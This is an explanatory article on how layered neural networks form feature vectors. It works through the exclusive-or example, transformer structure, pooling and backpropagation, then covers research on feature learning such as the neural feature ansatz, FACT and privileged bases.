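# Learned features in layered neural networks: how they form, how they are reused, and why they are hard to read

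## From raw input to feature vector

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list. The list a layer produces for one input is called a feature vector, a representation or an embedding. Engineers train a network for its final output, but other algorithms can use the feature vectors from its intermediate layers in place of the raw data, for instance to classify medical images or sort documents by topic.

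Most of these algorithms work poorly on raw data. If a camera moves slightly, nearly every pixel value may change, even though the photograph still shows the same dog. For a long time, people dealt with this by designing features by hand. A spam filter might count exclamation marks, and an image classifier might measure the directions of edges. According to *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, this was the dominant approach until deep learning. It took decades of human effort for each task, and little of the work in speech recognition, for example, carried over to vision. A very generic transformation with a huge number of dimensions avoids that labor and can fit any training set, but it often does poorly on new examples because it assumes little more than that similar inputs should get similar outputs.

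A deep network learns the transformation from raw input to feature vector during training. The designer still chooses the general family of functions, but this is much easier than finding the right function. The drawback is that training a network isn't guaranteed to find the best fit, whereas standard methods reliably find it for a linear model.

### What a layer computes

A layer consists of units called neurons, and each neuron outputs one number, its activation. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a nonlinear function to the total. *Neural Networks*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing, gives the example of a neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the input (0.5, 0.6, 0.1), the weighted sum is 0.37, and adding the bias gives 0.87. The sigmoid function, which maps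 any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns 0.87 into 0.70.

With the weights of all the neurons in a matrix W, one row per neuron, and their biases in a vector b, a single formula describes the whole layer:

h = φ(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, h is the feature vector, and φ is the activation function, which acts on each entry separately. A layer with 3 inputs and 100 neurons has 300 weights and 100 biases, and its feature vector has 100 entries. The weights determine how much each input counts toward each neuron, and in which direction. The bias shifts the point at which the neuron starts to respond. People choose φ and the number of neurons in advance. Training then sets the weights W and biases b through many small corrections that reduce the network's errors on example data.

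The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the simplest of the common activation functions. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without a nonlinear step like this between layers, any number of layers could be replaced by a single linear layer. For example, two layers with no activation function compute W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), a linear layer with one weight matrix and one bias vector.

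### The exclusive-or example

The exclusive-or function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A linear rule cannot compute it. Such a rule computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and returns 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. The input (0,0) should give 0, so b must be zero or less. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) should give 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive, and therefore their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be positive too. But (1,1) should give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be zero or less. The last two requirements force b to be positive, which contradicts the first.

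Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron cannot compute the XOR function, and *Neural Networks* presents their proof as one of the cleverest demonstrations that networks need several layers. A linear model cannot approximate XOR either, since fitting it by least squares to the four cases gives an output of 0.5 for all of them.

The solution in *Deep Feedforward Networks* puts a hidden layer, meaning a layer between the input and the output, in front of the linear rule. It has two neurons:

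h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output, or readout, is then h₁ − 2·h₂.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Sums before ReLU | Feature vector (h₁, h₂) | Readout h₁ − 2·h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

Before ReLU, the points lie on one straight line. Along that line the correct answer starts at 0, rises to 1 and falls back to 0, which a linear readout cannot match because it can only rise or only fall. ReLU changes only the −1 in the table, to 0. This moves the point for input (0,0) off the line, and a linear readout can then get all four cases right. Without ReLU, the same readout would equal 2 − x₁ − x₂, which gives 2 instead of 0 for the input (0,0).

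The hidden layer also loses information. It maps (0,1) and (1,0) to the same feature vector h, so no later algorithm can recover from h which of the two inputs was 1. This loss simplifies the readout for exclusive-or, but it could make another task impossible.

Large classifiers end in much the same way as this small one. The last layer computes one weighted sum per class, and the softmax function converts the sums into probabilities that add up to 1. As *Neural Networks* points out, this amounts to running logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on features that the earlier layers compute. Training therefore favors feature vectors that a linear rule can use, at least in the last hidden layer and for the task at hand.

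### Intermediate layers in larger networks

A deep network repeats the step from x to h many times, with each layer taking the previous layer's output as its input. Intermediate features are the outputs of the layers before the final one. These layers are called "hidden" because the training data contain the correct final output for each example but not what the layers in between should produce.

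In a convolutional network, the usual older design for images, each neuron takes its inputs from a small window of the image, perhaps 3 by 3 pixels. The network applies the same weights at every position, so a neuron that responds to a vertical edge in one corner has a counterpart at every other position. The layer formula still holds, but the matrix W is mostly zeros and repeats the same few weights. The output is a grid of positions with a list of numbers at each. Later layers usually have coarser grids and longer lists, and each position draws on a larger part of the original image.

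A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For images, the tokens are square patches of the picture. The network assigns each token a vector of fixed length d, together with information about its position, then passes all the vectors through a stack of blocks. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, say there are usually 12 to 96 or more blocks. Each block has two main parts, attention and a feedforward network.

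Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, three weight matrices turn its vector into a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the network multiplies its query entry by entry with the key of token j, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the square root of the number of entries in the key. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the network uses them to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors. A block runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer of 2017 had 8 heads per block, with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each, and a d of 512. Another matrix combines the heads' results into a single vector of length d.

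Attention makes a word's vector depend on its context. Jurafsky and Martin use the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road because "it" was too tired, or because "it" was too wide. The word "it" starts with the same vector in both sentences, although it refers to the chicken in the first and the road in the second. In many language models, each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, so the vector for "it" cannot reflect the later word "tired" or "wide" and may carry information about both the chicken and the road.

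The feedforward part handles each token separately. It is the exclusive-or network on a larger scale, with one hidden layer and a linear readout:

FFN(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

In the original transformer, the feed-forward network in each block maps a token's vector of 512 numbers to 2,048 hidden units and back to 512. Researchers who write about a "neuron" in a transformer usually mean one of these hidden units. The network's weights are the same for every token but differ from block to block.

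Two further elements hold the block together. Normalization rescales a token's vector before each part, by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation, which keeps the numbers in a range where training works well. And neither part replaces the vector that it receives. Each adds its result to it:

x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x″ = x′ + FFN(Norm(x′))

Attention also uses the vectors of the other tokens, which the first line leaves out. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that earlier attention and feedforward parts have added. What one block adds stays available to all later blocks unless one of them cancels it out.

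A phrase like "the features at layer 10" is ambiguous for a transformer. It can refer to the residual stream after the tenth block, which has d entries per token, or to the activations of the neurons inside that block, which typically number 4d per token.

### From many vectors to one

Most classifiers and clustering methods expect one vector per input, but convolutional networks and transformers produce many. A convolutional layer that outputs 2,048 numbers at each position in a 7-by-7 grid produces 49 vectors per image, or about 100,000 numbers. A transformer that cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 16-by-16-pixel patches produces 196 vectors, one per patch. Combining these vectors into one is called pooling.

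The simplest method is to average the vectors. Each entry of the pooled vector is the mean of that entry over all positions or tokens, so the 49 vectors above become one list of 2,048 numbers. Averaging keeps the overall strength of a feature but discards its location, and a small detail in one patch can be diluted by the 195 others. Taking the maximum of each entry preserves strong local responses, but one unusual patch can dominate the result.

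Another option in transformers is to keep the vector of a single token and rely on attention to have gathered information from the others. Some models add an extra token at the start of the input for this purpose. This would not work in a strictly left-to-right model, where the first token receives nothing from later ones, so the natural choice there is the last token, the only one that can draw on the whole text. The same layer of the same network can therefore yield quite different feature vectors, depending on the method used.

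### Using the vector, and reading it

Features are frozen when they come from a trained network whose weights no longer change, so the same raw input always produces the same vector. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on frozen features. In the exclusive-or network, a probe could learn to detect whether at least one input is 1 (h₁ − h₂) or whether both are (h₂), although neither was the original task. Fine-tuning continues to train the network's own weights on the new task, so the features change. Clustering groups examples whose feature vectors lie close together, without using labels. In the exclusive-or network, three groups would correspond to zero, one and two inputs equal to 1.

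These methods use the vector as a whole and don't require any single entry to mean anything. People who want to know what a network has extracted from an input often look at the entries one by one. This works in the exclusive-or network, where h₁ counts the ones and h₂ is positive only when both inputs are 1. But the textbook uses hand-picked weights for that network, and it notes that training would usually not find values so clean and easy to understand.

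It takes very little to spoil the clarity. Suppose one rotates the feature vectors, replacing h₁ and h₂ with

a = 0.6·h₁ − 0.8·h₂

b = 0.8·h₁ + 0.6·h₂

The input (0,0) still maps to (0, 0), while (0,1) and (1,0) map to (0.6, 0.8), and (1,1) maps to (0.4, 2.2). The readout 2.2a − 0.4b gives 0, 1, 1, 0 as before. The distances between the points are also unchanged, so distance-based clustering finds the same groups. But the value of a is 0 when neither input is 1, 0.6 when one is, and 0.4 when both are, so a person would struggle to say what a measures.

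Whether trained networks look like this depends partly on which part of the network one examines. An activation function works on each neuron separately, which gives the neurons' axes a special role. The residual stream has no such function, and Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate it, along with every matrix connected to it, without changing the model's behavior. They also calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and they expected vectors of this kind to be unusually hard to interpret. Yet they had also had much less success understanding the feedforward layers, where the neurons are, than understanding attention. Evidently, a vector that an algorithm can use easily can still be hard for a person to read, and rotation is only one possible reason.

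## How training shapes the weights

Training sets the weights of a large network, whereas the textbook's exclusive-or example used weights chosen by hand. Training starts from random values and repeatedly makes small corrections. Each correction uses the gradient, which gives, for every weight in every layer, how fast the error would rise if that weight increased. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in a single backward pass through the network.

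### How a hidden neuron gets its update

Suppose the exclusive-or network has one wrong weight, so that its readout is h₁ − h₂ instead of h₁ − 2·h₂. For the input (1,1), the feature vector is (2, 1) and the output y is 1, while the correct answer d is 0. If the error is E = ½(y − d)², backpropagation computes the gradients for the hidden neurons in four steps.

1. As the output increases, the error rises at the rate y − d, which is 1 here. The output should therefore go down.
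2. The readout multiplies h₁ by 1 and h₂ by −1. Raising h₁ would raise the error and raising h₂ would lower it, so their gradients are 1 and −1.
3. The program multiplies each gradient by the slope of the activation function. ReLU has slope 1 when the weighted sum is positive and 0 when it is negative. Both sums are positive here, so the values stay at 1 and −1.
4. It multiplies the result by the input that each weight acts on. Both inputs are 1, so the gradient is 1 for each weight of the first neuron and −1 for each weight of the second. A bias behaves like a weight on an input that is always 1.

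Each weight then moves against its gradient by an amount the learning rate controls. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first neuron's weights fall from 1 to 0.9 and its bias from 0 to −0.1. The second neuron's weights rise from 1 to 1.1 and its bias from −1 to −0.9. The readout weights go from 1 to 0.8 and from −1 to −1.1. The output for (1,1) drops from 1 to −0.07, which is nearly right, but the outputs for (0,1) and (1,0) drop from 1 to 0.42. The total error over the four cases still falls from 0.5 to 0.34, but later steps have to correct the new errors at (0,1) and (1,0).

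In a deeper network, a hidden neuron usually feeds many neurons in the next layer. Its gradient is then a sum over all of them:

∂E/∂hᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ · ∂E/∂zⱼ

Here zⱼ is the weighted sum inside neuron j of the next layer, and wⱼᵢ is the weight from neuron i to neuron j. Once the program has these values for one layer, it can repeat steps 3 and 4 there and move on to the layer below.

Only one weight was wrong at the start, and changing it from −1 to −2 would have solved the problem, but the update changed all eight weights and biases. Before the update, the second neuron was active only when both inputs were 1. Now it also has an activation of 0.2 when only one input is 1. The training data contain no correct values for h₁ or h₂, so a hidden neuron receives only the direction in which its activation should move to reduce the output error, given the current values of all the other weights.

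Many different hidden features can produce the same output. For example, if two linear layers are trained to reproduce their input, the first can stretch or rotate the data in any way that the second undoes. *Learning the identity* (2026) analyzes which of these solutions training finds. Networks usually train on small random batches of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent, and the resulting noise favors some hidden geometries over others even though all of them compute the same function. For these two layers, the favored geometry depends on the noise in the target values.

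### Hidden features in 1986, and the detour through pretraining

Seppo Linnainmaa described the underlying method for computing derivatives in 1970, and Paul Werbos applied it to neural networks in a 1974 dissertation. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made the method famous in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). They were mainly interested in what the hidden units come to represent.

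One network with six binary inputs learned to detect whether the input pattern was symmetrical, using two hidden neurons. In each neuron, the weights for mirrored positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the weighted inputs of a symmetrical pattern summed to zero. Within each half, the weights had the ratio 1:2:4, which ensured that no other pattern summed to zero. Training began with small random weights because two neurons with identical connections would receive identical updates and stay identical.

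A second network learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", it had to name the relatives. The input had a separate unit for every person, so nothing in it showed who belonged to which generation. Yet after 1,500 passes over 100 of the 104 facts, one hidden neuron mainly separated English from Italian people, another encoded the generation and a third the branch of the family. The network also got the four facts left out of training right. To make the weights easier to interpret, Rumelhart and colleagues shrank every weight by 0.2% after each change, a technique called weight decay that is now a standard part of training.

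Networks with many hidden layers were harder to train, and often did worse than networks with one or two. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) got around this by training one layer at a time. They trained the first layer to model the input images without labels, froze it, used its outputs as the data for the next layer, and repeated the process. After a final round of fine-tuning, a network with three hidden layers misclassified 1.25% of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The best ordinary networks built without special knowledge of images misclassified 1.5%.

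Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues (2006), in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, tested which parts of layer-by-layer pretraining mattered. They replaced Hinton's probabilistic layers with autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input, and got the same 1.4% error on MNIST with both. The error was 2.0% when they used labels to train each layer in turn, 2.4% for a deep network without pretraining and 1.9% for a shallow one. They suspected that gradient descent from random weights gets stuck in poor solutions. But even the networks without pretraining fit the training images almost perfectly, so on this task pretraining helped by producing features that worked better on new images.

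Layer-by-layer pretraining soon became unnecessary. Glorot and Bengio (2010) investigated why training from random weights had worked so badly in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*. A year later, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio reported in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that deep ReLU networks could reach their best performance without pretraining, provided that they had large labeled datasets. Tóth's *Phone Recognition with Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* found the same in speech recognition, where ReLU networks with four or five hidden layers matched pretrained ones. Today "pretraining" usually means training all the layers together on a very large dataset, often without human labels, before adapting the network to a particular task.

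### What different objectives keep and discard

Backpropagation works with any error measure that has a gradient, and the choice of measure determines which information is worth keeping.

A network trained on labels can succeed using any feature that separates the classes in its training data, even one the designer didn't intend. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) trained a network on images that paired an ordinary photograph with a handwritten digit. Either half could identify the class, but the first layer put most of its weight on the digit. When they added a small star to photographs of trucks and planes, gold for one and black for the other, the network relied on the star alone. A third network detected lipstick in portraits with 90.79% accuracy. Replacing everyone's lips with those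 of one person lowered its accuracy by only 3.66%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%. A feature vector from that network could be a poor starting point for other tasks that depend on the lips.

In reconstruction training, the network learns to rebuild its input from the feature vector. If the vector is shorter than the input, some information must be lost, and discarding whatever varies least adds the least error. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that a linear autoencoder that uses the same weights to encode and decode does best by keeping exactly the directions in which the data vary most. Suppose one direction has a variance of 9, another has a variance of 1, and there is room for only one. Dropping the second gives an average squared error of 1 instead of 9, so the best solution drops it even if it is the only one that matters for a later task. Bengio and colleagues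 ran into this problem when predicting a quantity related to cotton futures from 13 measures of past returns. Their network had an error rate of 43.0% without pretraining and 35.8% with pretraining on the inputs alone. When the labels also guided the training of the first layer, the error fell to 31.4%.

Another objective trains the network to give similar feature vectors to two copies of an image that have been cropped, recolored or blurred in different ways. The network could do this by giving every image the same vector, so a common version requires it to pick out a copy's partner from among copies of other images. This favors features that survive the alterations and still tell images apart. The designer's choice of alterations therefore determines what the network discards. Random recoloring, for example, makes color an unreliable clue, which helps with recognizing dogs in any light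 but may hurt with distinguishing ripe fruit from unripe.

In next-token prediction, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Text provides the correct next token at every position, without human labeling. Grammar, topic, tone and facts about the people in a story all affect what is likely to follow, so encoding them can help reduce the error. Two passages with the same likely continuations can share a final vector even if their wording differs. Attention also makes features in earlier layers available to later tokens, so those features can contain information that has little to do with the next token.

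Each of these objectives affects which information a feature vector keeps. A vector made for one purpose can work well for another, but only to the extent that the information the new purpose needs was useful in training or happened to survive it.

### Lazy training and feature learning

A network can also learn its task without learning much in the way of features. If the weights stay very close to their random starting values θ₀, the output is approximately a linear function of the change in the weights:

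f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ is the set of all the weights, and the gradient is taken with respect to θ. Because this gradient is evaluated at the random initial weights, it acts as a fixed list of features for the input x, and training only changes how much each feature contributes to the output. Researchers call this the lazy regime.

Very wide networks can end up in the lazy regime, where the output changes substantially while the features barely change. If a hidden layer has m neurons, theoretical work often divides each neuron's contribution to the output by √m. The output then changes by about 1 when every activation changes by about 1/√m in the right direction, since m changes of that size, each divided by √m, add up to 1. With 10,000 neurons, that is a change of about 0.01 per neuron. Narrower layers and small starting weights encourage a feature-learning regime,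 in which the hidden activations change a lot.

Both regimes can fit the training data. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained two networks to detect glasses in portraits, keeping the first layer of one fixed at its random initial values. Both fit the training images equally well, but the fully trained network made far fewer errors on new images, and its first-layer weights had concentrated on the pixels around the eyes. In another experiment, each picture was labeled by the color of a small star in its corner. When the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on its 553 training images, its features had hardly changed and its test accuracy was about 80%. With further training, the weights concentrated on the star and test accuracy rose to 99.38%.

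Learning features doesn't always improve accuracy. The same researchers report that, on 121 mostly small tabular datasets, ordinary neural networks averaged 79.37% accuracy, while the neural tangent kernel, a method that corresponds to an infinitely wide network in the lazy regime, averaged 82.70%. Feature learning still matters for reusing hidden layers, because a lazy network's intermediate feature vectors are close to a random transformation of the input and contain little that is specific to its training.

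### The neural feature ansatz

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed a formula, the neural feature ansatz, for what the weights look like when features change. An ansatz is an educated guess about the form of a solution. The formula relates two matrices, each with one row and one column per input.

The first matrix is W₁ᵀW₁, where W₁ holds the weights of the first layer. Its diagonal entry for an input is the sum of the squares of the weights attached to that input. An off-diagonal entry shows whether the neurons tend to use two inputs together. The matrix therefore records which directions in the input the layer amplifies, but not which neurons amplify them, because replacing W₁ with RW₁, where R is a rotation, leaves W₁ᵀW₁ unchanged.

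The second matrix is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

AGOP = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

This time the gradient is with respect to the inputs, so it measures how much the output f would change if each input changed slightly. The formula averages over N training examples. Each diagonal entry is the average squared response to one input, which *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) treats as a measure of the input's importance. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which a small change to the data affects the output most.

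The ansatz is that after training,

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ AGOP^α

for some positive number α. Raising the matrix to a power means raising its eigenvalues to that power and keeping its eigenvectors. Radhakrishnan and colleagues first used α = 1, and a 2024 version of their work used α = ½. For deeper layers, the same relation should hold between the layer's weights and the gradient with respect to that layer's inputs.

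The exclusive-or network satisfies the ansatz exactly. Both of its hidden neurons have the weights (1, 1), so W₁ᵀW₁ is [[2, 2], [2, 2]]. Its output depends only on x₁ + x₂, so the gradient always has two equal entries and the AGOP is a multiple of [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. Any positive power of the AGOP is also a multiple of that matrix, as is W₁ᵀW₁. Training can produce such a match in a simple case where the first layer starts at zero and there is only one training example x. Step 4 of backpropagation then always adds a multiple of x to each row of W₁, so every row remains a multiple of x. The gradient of f is a weighted sum of those rows, so W₁ᵀW₁ and the AGOP are both multiples of xxᵀ.

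For real networks, the evidence is mostly empirical. In four tasks with photographs of faces, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found correlations between 0.970 and 0.998 for the first layer. They also trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on the 121 tabular datasets, where the median correlation was above 0.85. In these tests, they started the first layer near zero and subtracted each layer's starting weights before computing WᵀW, so the correlations describe the change in the weights during training rather than the whole weight matrix.

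A correlation between two properties of the same trained network doesn't show that one explains the other, so a more direct test is to use the AGOP to learn features without backpropagation. The "recursive feature machine" does this. It fits a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between examples, then computes the AGOP of the fitted function, uses it to rescale the distances between examples, and repeats. This raised average accuracy on the tabular datasets from 83.76% to 85.37%. On 12 face tasks, the main direction it found correlated at more than 0.99 with that of a neural network's first layer. The AGOP evidently picks out useful features, whether or not gradient descent follows the formula exactly.

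### A proof and a counterexample

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the ansatz holds with exponent α = 1/L for deep linear networks, which have L layers and no activation function. A network with one neuron per layer and the same weight w in every layer shows why. Its output is w^L·x, so the AGOP is w^(2L), and W₁ᵀW₁ is w², which is the AGOP raised to the power 1/L. With three layers and w = 2, the AGOP is 64 and W₁ᵀW₁ is 4, the cube root of 64.

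The general proof needs neighboring layers to be balanced in the same sense, meaning that WₗWₗᵀ = Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁. For two layers, this gives

AGOP = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²

and the same substitution works for any depth. Under gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, layers that start balanced stay balanced, so the relation holds at every moment. Layers that start unbalanced stay unbalanced unless there is weight decay. With weight decay of strength λ, the imbalance shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt) over the training time t, and the ansatz holds in the limit. In experiments with ordinary gradient descent, the matrices also lined up, but more slowly in deeper networks.

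Activation functions break the proof. Tansley and colleagues give the example

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)

with both inputs drawn evenly from −1 to 1. A network with two hidden neurons can compute this exactly by letting each neuron pass on one input. W₁ is then the identity matrix, and so is W₁ᵀW₁. The gradient depends on which inputs are positive:

| Signs of (x₁, x₂) | Gradient of f | Outer product |
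|---|---|---|
| (+, +) | (1, 1) | [[1, 1], [1, 1]] |
| (+, −) | (1, 0) | [[1, 0], [0, 0]] |
| (−, +) | (0, 1) | [[0, 0], [0, 1]] |
| (−, −) | (0, 0) | [[0, 0], [0, 0]] |

Each case is equally likely, so the AGOP is ¼[[2, 1], [1, 2]], with eigenvalues ¾ and ¼. These stay unequal when raised to any positive power α, but W₁ᵀW₁ is the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are equal, so the ansatz fails for every positive α. Scaling up one neuron's weights and scaling down its readout weight to compensate doesn't help, because W₁ᵀW₁ still has zeros off the diagonal, while every positive power of the AGOP has nonzero entries there.

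The example also shows that correlation can be misleading. Listed in order, the entries of the identity matrix are (1, 0, 0, 1) and those of the AGOP are (½, ¼, ¼, ½). Each entry of the second list is a quarter of the corresponding entry of the first plus ¼, so their correlation is exactly 1, though the matrices are not proportional. Matrices this small are an extreme case, but even a very high correlation is weaker evidence than proportionality.

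Adding a third neuron with the weights (1, 1) and a readout weight of zero restores the match, because W₁ᵀW₁ becomes [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The new neuron has no effect on the output, so whether the ansatz holds depends on how the weights implement the function, not just on the function itself. Weight decay would tend to remove such a neuron. Tansley and colleagues also point out that the right AGOP doesn't guarantee a good fit, because adding a large constant to a perfect network's output ruins its predictions without changing any gradient of that output.

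### Alternatives to the ansatz

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, start from a condition that must hold when training ends. At that point, the pull of the data on the weights exactly balances the pull of weight decay toward zero. Multiplying this condition by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ (∇ₕℓᵢ) h(xᵢ)ᵀ

Here h(xᵢ) is the layer's input for example i, ∇ₕℓᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to h, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of weight decay. The formula, called FACT, holds for any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, with any activation function, and has no exponent to tune. It generally matched the final weights better than the AGOP did in ReLU networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

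The ansatz fails much more badly in another constructed case than in the ReLU example. The target is 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and nearly all the examples are the same point, (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point, the output is slightly sensitive to x₁ and x₂ and not at all to x₃ and x₄, so the AGOP almost entirely reflects the first pair. But a few other examples force the network to learn x₃x₄ as well, and this term requires much larger weights. In a trained network, the cosine similarity with WᵀW was 0.994 for FACT and less than 0.068 for the AGOP.

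The two formulas often agree in more ordinary settings. Boix-Adsera and colleagues show that, for one family of kernel methods, they differ only in how they measure the similarity between pairs of examples. In a modular arithmetic task, the two measures were almost proportional. On 120 tabular datasets, a recursive feature machine had nearly the same accuracy with FACT (85.22%) as with the AGOP (85.10%). FACT is less useful for following how features develop, because it needs weight decay and its correlation with the weights is low for most of training, then rises sharply at the end.

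Other work looks at the steps in between. According to *The Reference Matters* (2026), a small gradient step changes WᵀW by roughly the product of a layer's input features and their gradients, the same kind of product that appears in FACT. Beaglehole et al. (2024), in *Feature Learning as Alignment*, trace the ansatz to an alignment that arises during gradient descent, and strengthen that alignment by changing the update rule. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) instead proposes that each layer picks up the patterns in its input that correlate with the labels. A complicated interaction may matter for single examples but has little influence on the weights if its effects cancel when the gradient averages over the data.

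Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, proposes a weaker condition than the ansatz. The two matrices must share their eigenvectors, but their eigenvalues need no fixed relation. The ReLU counterexample meets this condition because every direction is an eigenvector of the identity matrix. However, doubling the first neuron's weights and halving its readout weight breaks the condition without changing the function. In Nyström's experiments, better predictions didn't reliably bring better alignment. The error fell about a thousandfold, but one measure of the mismatch between the neurons' on-off patterns and the geometry of the weights did not shrink. Nyström concludes that alignment varies by layer and scale and isn't a universal result of training.

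## How the activation function shapes the features

The neural feature ansatz does not specify whether features line up with individual neurons. That depends largely on the activation function. Its shape also affects how much information about the input the feature vector retains, and therefore which other tasks can use the vector.

### Rotation and the privileged basis

Like the exclusive-or features, any feature vector h that feeds only into linear maps can be rotated without changing the output. If the next layer computes Ah, we can replace h with Rh, where R is a rotation, and A with AR⁻¹. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Softmax Linear Units* that any invertible matrix would work, not only a rotation. Finding meaningful directions in such a vector therefore requires a search.

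An activation function that acts on each entry separately breaks this symmetry. For example, ReLU turns the vector v = (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we instead rotate v by 45 degrees before applying ReLU, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The result therefore depends on the directions along which ReLU acts, which researchers call a privileged basis. In a transformer, the feedforward neurons have a privileged basis, while the residual stream and the vectors inside attention do not. A privileged basis makes it plausible that features will line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

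Some freedom remains even with an activation function. One can reorder the neurons. With tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, one can flip the sign of everything going into and out of a neuron, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). With ReLU, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its readout weight by the same number. In the exclusive-or network, multiplying by 10 for the second neuron gives

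h₂ = ReLU(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10)

and the readout becomes h₁ − 0.2·h₂. The outputs are the same as before. But the feature vector for (1,1) moves from (2, 1) to (2, 10), and its distance from the vector for (0,1) grows from 1.4 to 10. The distance between the vectors for (0,0) and (0,1) is still 1. A linear probe can compensate for this by changing its weights, but a clustering algorithm that relies on distances cannot.

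Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that a broad class of such changes reduces to adding, duplicating and scaling features. When they trained two-neuron ReLU networks on exclusive-or from random starting weights, they found six solutions in two families. The similarities between feature vectors in one family were nearly uncorrelated with those in the other. With extra neurons, the similarities could be nearly uncorrelated even between networks that compute exactly the same function. Under certain conditions, choosing the solution with the smallest weights removes the ambiguity, and features that contribute more to the output then count for more in the geometry. Weight decay may therefore also make distances between feature vectors more meaningful.

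### Moving the privileged directions

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether features follow the activation function or the neuron axes. Normally the two coincide, so Bird separated them by applying tanh along a different set of directions:

σ(x) = Σᵢ tanh(x · bᵢ) bᵢ

The bᵢ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. If they point along the neuron axes, the function is ordinary tanh. Rotating them keeps the function's shape but changes which directions it privileges.

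The networks were small autoencoders for MNIST or CIFAR images, with a short feature vector in the middle. Bird removed other influences that might favor the neuron axes. Having the networks reconstruct images avoided an output layer with one neuron per class. Bird trained them with gradient descent with momentum, because most adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each weight separately, treat the axes as special. Bird also left out normalization and weight decay. In the main experiment, the activation function came only after the layer under study, so it could not directly squash the feature vectors into a particular shape.

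To find out where the feature vectors pointed, Bird rotated a cone through a full circle in the plane of each pair of privileged directions and measured the share of test images whose vectors fell inside it. The cone extended about 26 degrees to each side of its axis. If feature vectors cluster around the privileged directions, the share peaks every 90 degrees.

Before training, the cone contained very few images at any angle. After training, the counts rose and fell in a regular pattern that matched the privileged directions, and in some planes the peaks covered around 90% of the images. Bird repeated the sweep with the neuron axes and with random directions in a network with 10 neurons in the layer. Neither produced a regular pattern, so the features had followed the privileged directions of the activation function.

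The clusters didn't always lie along the privileged directions. In some networks they lay midway between them, particularly when Bird used one more direction than there were neurons and spaced the directions evenly. In others, the clusters were so diffuse that Bird could detect them only with a wider cone. A few privileged directions also seemed to have a meaning. One separated ships and airplanes from frogs and horses, perhaps by the amount of sky or water in the picture. Bird picked these examples by hand, and other directions showed no such pattern.

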